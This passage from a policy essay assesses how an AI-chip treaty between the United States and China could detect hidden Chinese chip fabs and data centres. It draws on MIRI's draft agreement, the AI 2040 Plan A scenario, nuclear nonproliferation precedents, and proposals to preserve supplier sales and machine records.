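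Packaging is a weaker target for tracking because Chinese companies are already among the world's largest in ordinary chip packaging and are now learning the advanced kind that joins memory to processors.

### Finished chips and Plan A

A hidden fab's chips are useful only if they run somewhere, and running them takes far more power than making them. The fab that starts 3,000 wafers a month draws about 6 megawatts and makes 1.08 million processors a year. If each processor uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling, a year's output draws more than 1,000 megawatts, over 170 times as much as the fab. Chinese chips don't use less power than foreign ones, so localization doesn't weaken power use as a signal.

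A programme could, however, spread its chips over many buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed every smaller one. The programme would need more than 100 sites to keep each one below that limit. Scher and Thiergart think such dispersal is a real problem. They estimate that 5,000 H100 processors need only about 6 megawatts, and note that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. They would therefore track the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

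*How to Catch a GPU* argues that even when covert fabs become feasible, they will be easier to find than the data centres a treaty must look for. That is plausible if one small cluster is enough to break the agreement, because inspectors might find a fab before they find any particular small data centre. But a fab that makes a million chips is harder to find than the data centres that house those chips, taken together.

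MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and, where available, serial number of every chip in those clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips.

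Existing records are a poor starting point for such a register. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, and predicts that further work will leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. A treaty with Chinese cooperation should do better, because these smugglers were evading American export controls that Beijing had no duty to enforce. But chips from a hidden Chinese fab would be harder to trace than smuggled chips, which were at least first sold by a foreign company.

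The most detailed plan to rely on chip tracking is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would lead to the rest. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

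Their supplement on covert projects estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 percent confidence range assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries were competent. Alexander also writes that at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips would be under audit. That is a much stronger claim, because if China owned a tenth of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4 percent of the world total would mean hiding 14 percent of its own.

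Plan A treats new production as the easier part to control. Alexander calls controlling it "easy" because only a few factories can make AI chips and auditors could work in all of them. In the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The project can get leaked algorithms but no new chips.

A hidden fab would invalidate that last assumption. If a 7-nanometre-class processor does a third of an H100's work, the fab starting 3,000 wafers a month would add the equivalent of 360,000 H100s a year and double the covert project's computing power in about 17 months. The project would still be tiny next to the declared data centres. But Alexander says a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would take somewhat more than a decade to become decisive, and a steady supply of new chips would shorten that time. Plan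 A's margin of safety therefore depends on finding hidden fabs as well as existing chips.

### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Nuclear specialists have already debated what happens when a state no longer needs foreign suppliers. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (*International Security*, 2014), R. Scott Kemp of MIT examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that export controls can't reliably stop a determined state, because even developing countries can build simple centrifuges without outside help. The basic design dates from the 1950s, and small teams reproduced it with ordinary workshop equipment. Kemp therefore thought governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

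Two earlier books give reasons to doubt that supplier controls matter so little. In *Peddling Peril* (2010), David Albright described how Pakistan, Iran and Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts abroad, which gave foreign governments chances to discover or disrupt their programmes. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argued that many weapons programmes fail because political leaders mismanage their scientists. A badly run state may therefore fail at a technology that a small team could master in principle. Albright's evidence weakens Kemp's position less than Hymans's does, since states may buy parts because it is quicker, even when they could make them.

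Kemp's argument applies less well to fabs than to centrifuges. A centrifuge plant runs thousands of copies of one fairly simple machine on a single material. A fab combines dozens of kinds of machine with perhaps 40 materials, and a state must be able to make or stockpile every one of them. Old technology is also less useful in chips, because a processor several generations old may be too slow to matter, while a centrifuge from the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a bomb. Both differences give supplier controls more time to work.

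China is much better equipped than the developing countries Kemp had in mind. It has a huge chemical industry, experienced fab engineers and declared plants where it can openly test domestic products. Hymans's objection is also weaker against a country that already makes advanced chips in volume. Kemp's conclusion probably holds for China in the long run, but it will come true one input at a time, and supplier records will remain useful until China can get every essential input at home.

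Tracking also requires less of suppliers than the export controls Kemp criticised. An export control has to keep a product out of a country, but a treaty body only needs to know who bought it. Chinese fabs with nothing to hide would have less reason to replace a foreign supplier that kept records than one that refused to sell. A treaty that guaranteed supply could therefore slow the switch to domestic suppliers and keep foreign sales records useful for longer.

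### What to record while imports still matter

If import records are going to lose their value, the treaty's parties can at least collect them first. These records would help form a baseline of what China had already bought, where its machines were and which plants could make chip materials. Inspectors would later use the baseline to judge whether China's declarations were complete.

Arms control treaties have often begun with the parties exchanging information about their weapons. According to MIRI's draft, the naval powers exchanged inventories of their largest warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms under START I in 1991.

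Old records can also help inspectors reconstruct a secret programme. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors compared its declared uranium with years of operating records from its enrichment plant, and by 1993 they had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. They could do this because the plant had kept the records and the government handed them over.

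For chip materials and machines, foreign companies hold many of the relevant records. Some would stay useful much longer than others:

| Record | Who holds it now | How long it stays useful | What a later treaty might never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of imported lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | 20 years or more | Where missing machines went |
| Service visits and laser chambers | ASML, Gigaphoton | Several years | How heavily a fab used its machines |
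| Photoresist deliveries by customer | Mostly Japanese makers | About a year, or longer if a state rotates its stock | Early diversions from declared fabs |
| Resin, acid generators, precursors and mask blanks | Specialised suppliers | Years, since many keep well | The size of a hidden stock |
| High-bandwidth memory sales | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years | How many processors a stockpile could equip |
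| Chinese chemical plants and their first sales | Chinese companies and ministries | As long as China updates the list | Pilot plants that closed or moved |

Inspectors should also collect a small library of foreign and Chinese photoresists, which would let a laboratory compare residue from a suspected drain with known products. Photoresist spoils, so the laboratory would have to record each sample's chemical composition soon after receiving it.

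The machine register would probably be the most valuable part, because the larger hypothetical fab needs only four ASML machines and each lasts for decades. Suppose ASML's records showed 300 immersion machines in China and inspectors found 296. The missing four would be enough for that fab, and Beijing would have to explain where they were. Domestic production would gradually make the register incomplete. If Aishengna met its plan for 2027 and then made 20 machines a year, it would have built 85 by the end of 2030. Inspectors who arrived in 2031 would have to rely on Chinese records to trace those machines.

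A treaty's deadlines may come too late to catch earlier diversions. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to register their chips, but the supplement to Plan A assumes that cheating would start a year before the deal. The sales records that sellers hand over should therefore start several years before talks began, though companies eventually discard such records. Japanese law, for instance, requires companies to keep accounting books for only ten years, and the books may not show which bottle went to which fab.

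Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could require their companies to preserve these records now, without a treaty or China's consent. The companies could keep the files themselves, so no rival or foreign government would see their customer lists unless an agreement took effect. Storage would cost very little, and the records would still be available if negotiations didn't begin for ten years.

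A treaty signed after China stopped importing could still count machines and inspect plants, but it would have to accept China's account of what it already owned. In the middle scenario, a hidden fab needs no imports by 2032. If the parties signed in 2029, such a fab would still need to buy from abroad for three years unless it had stockpiled, and foreign sellers could report those purchases. If they signed in 2034, a fab that opened in 2032 might not appear in any foreign company's sales records.
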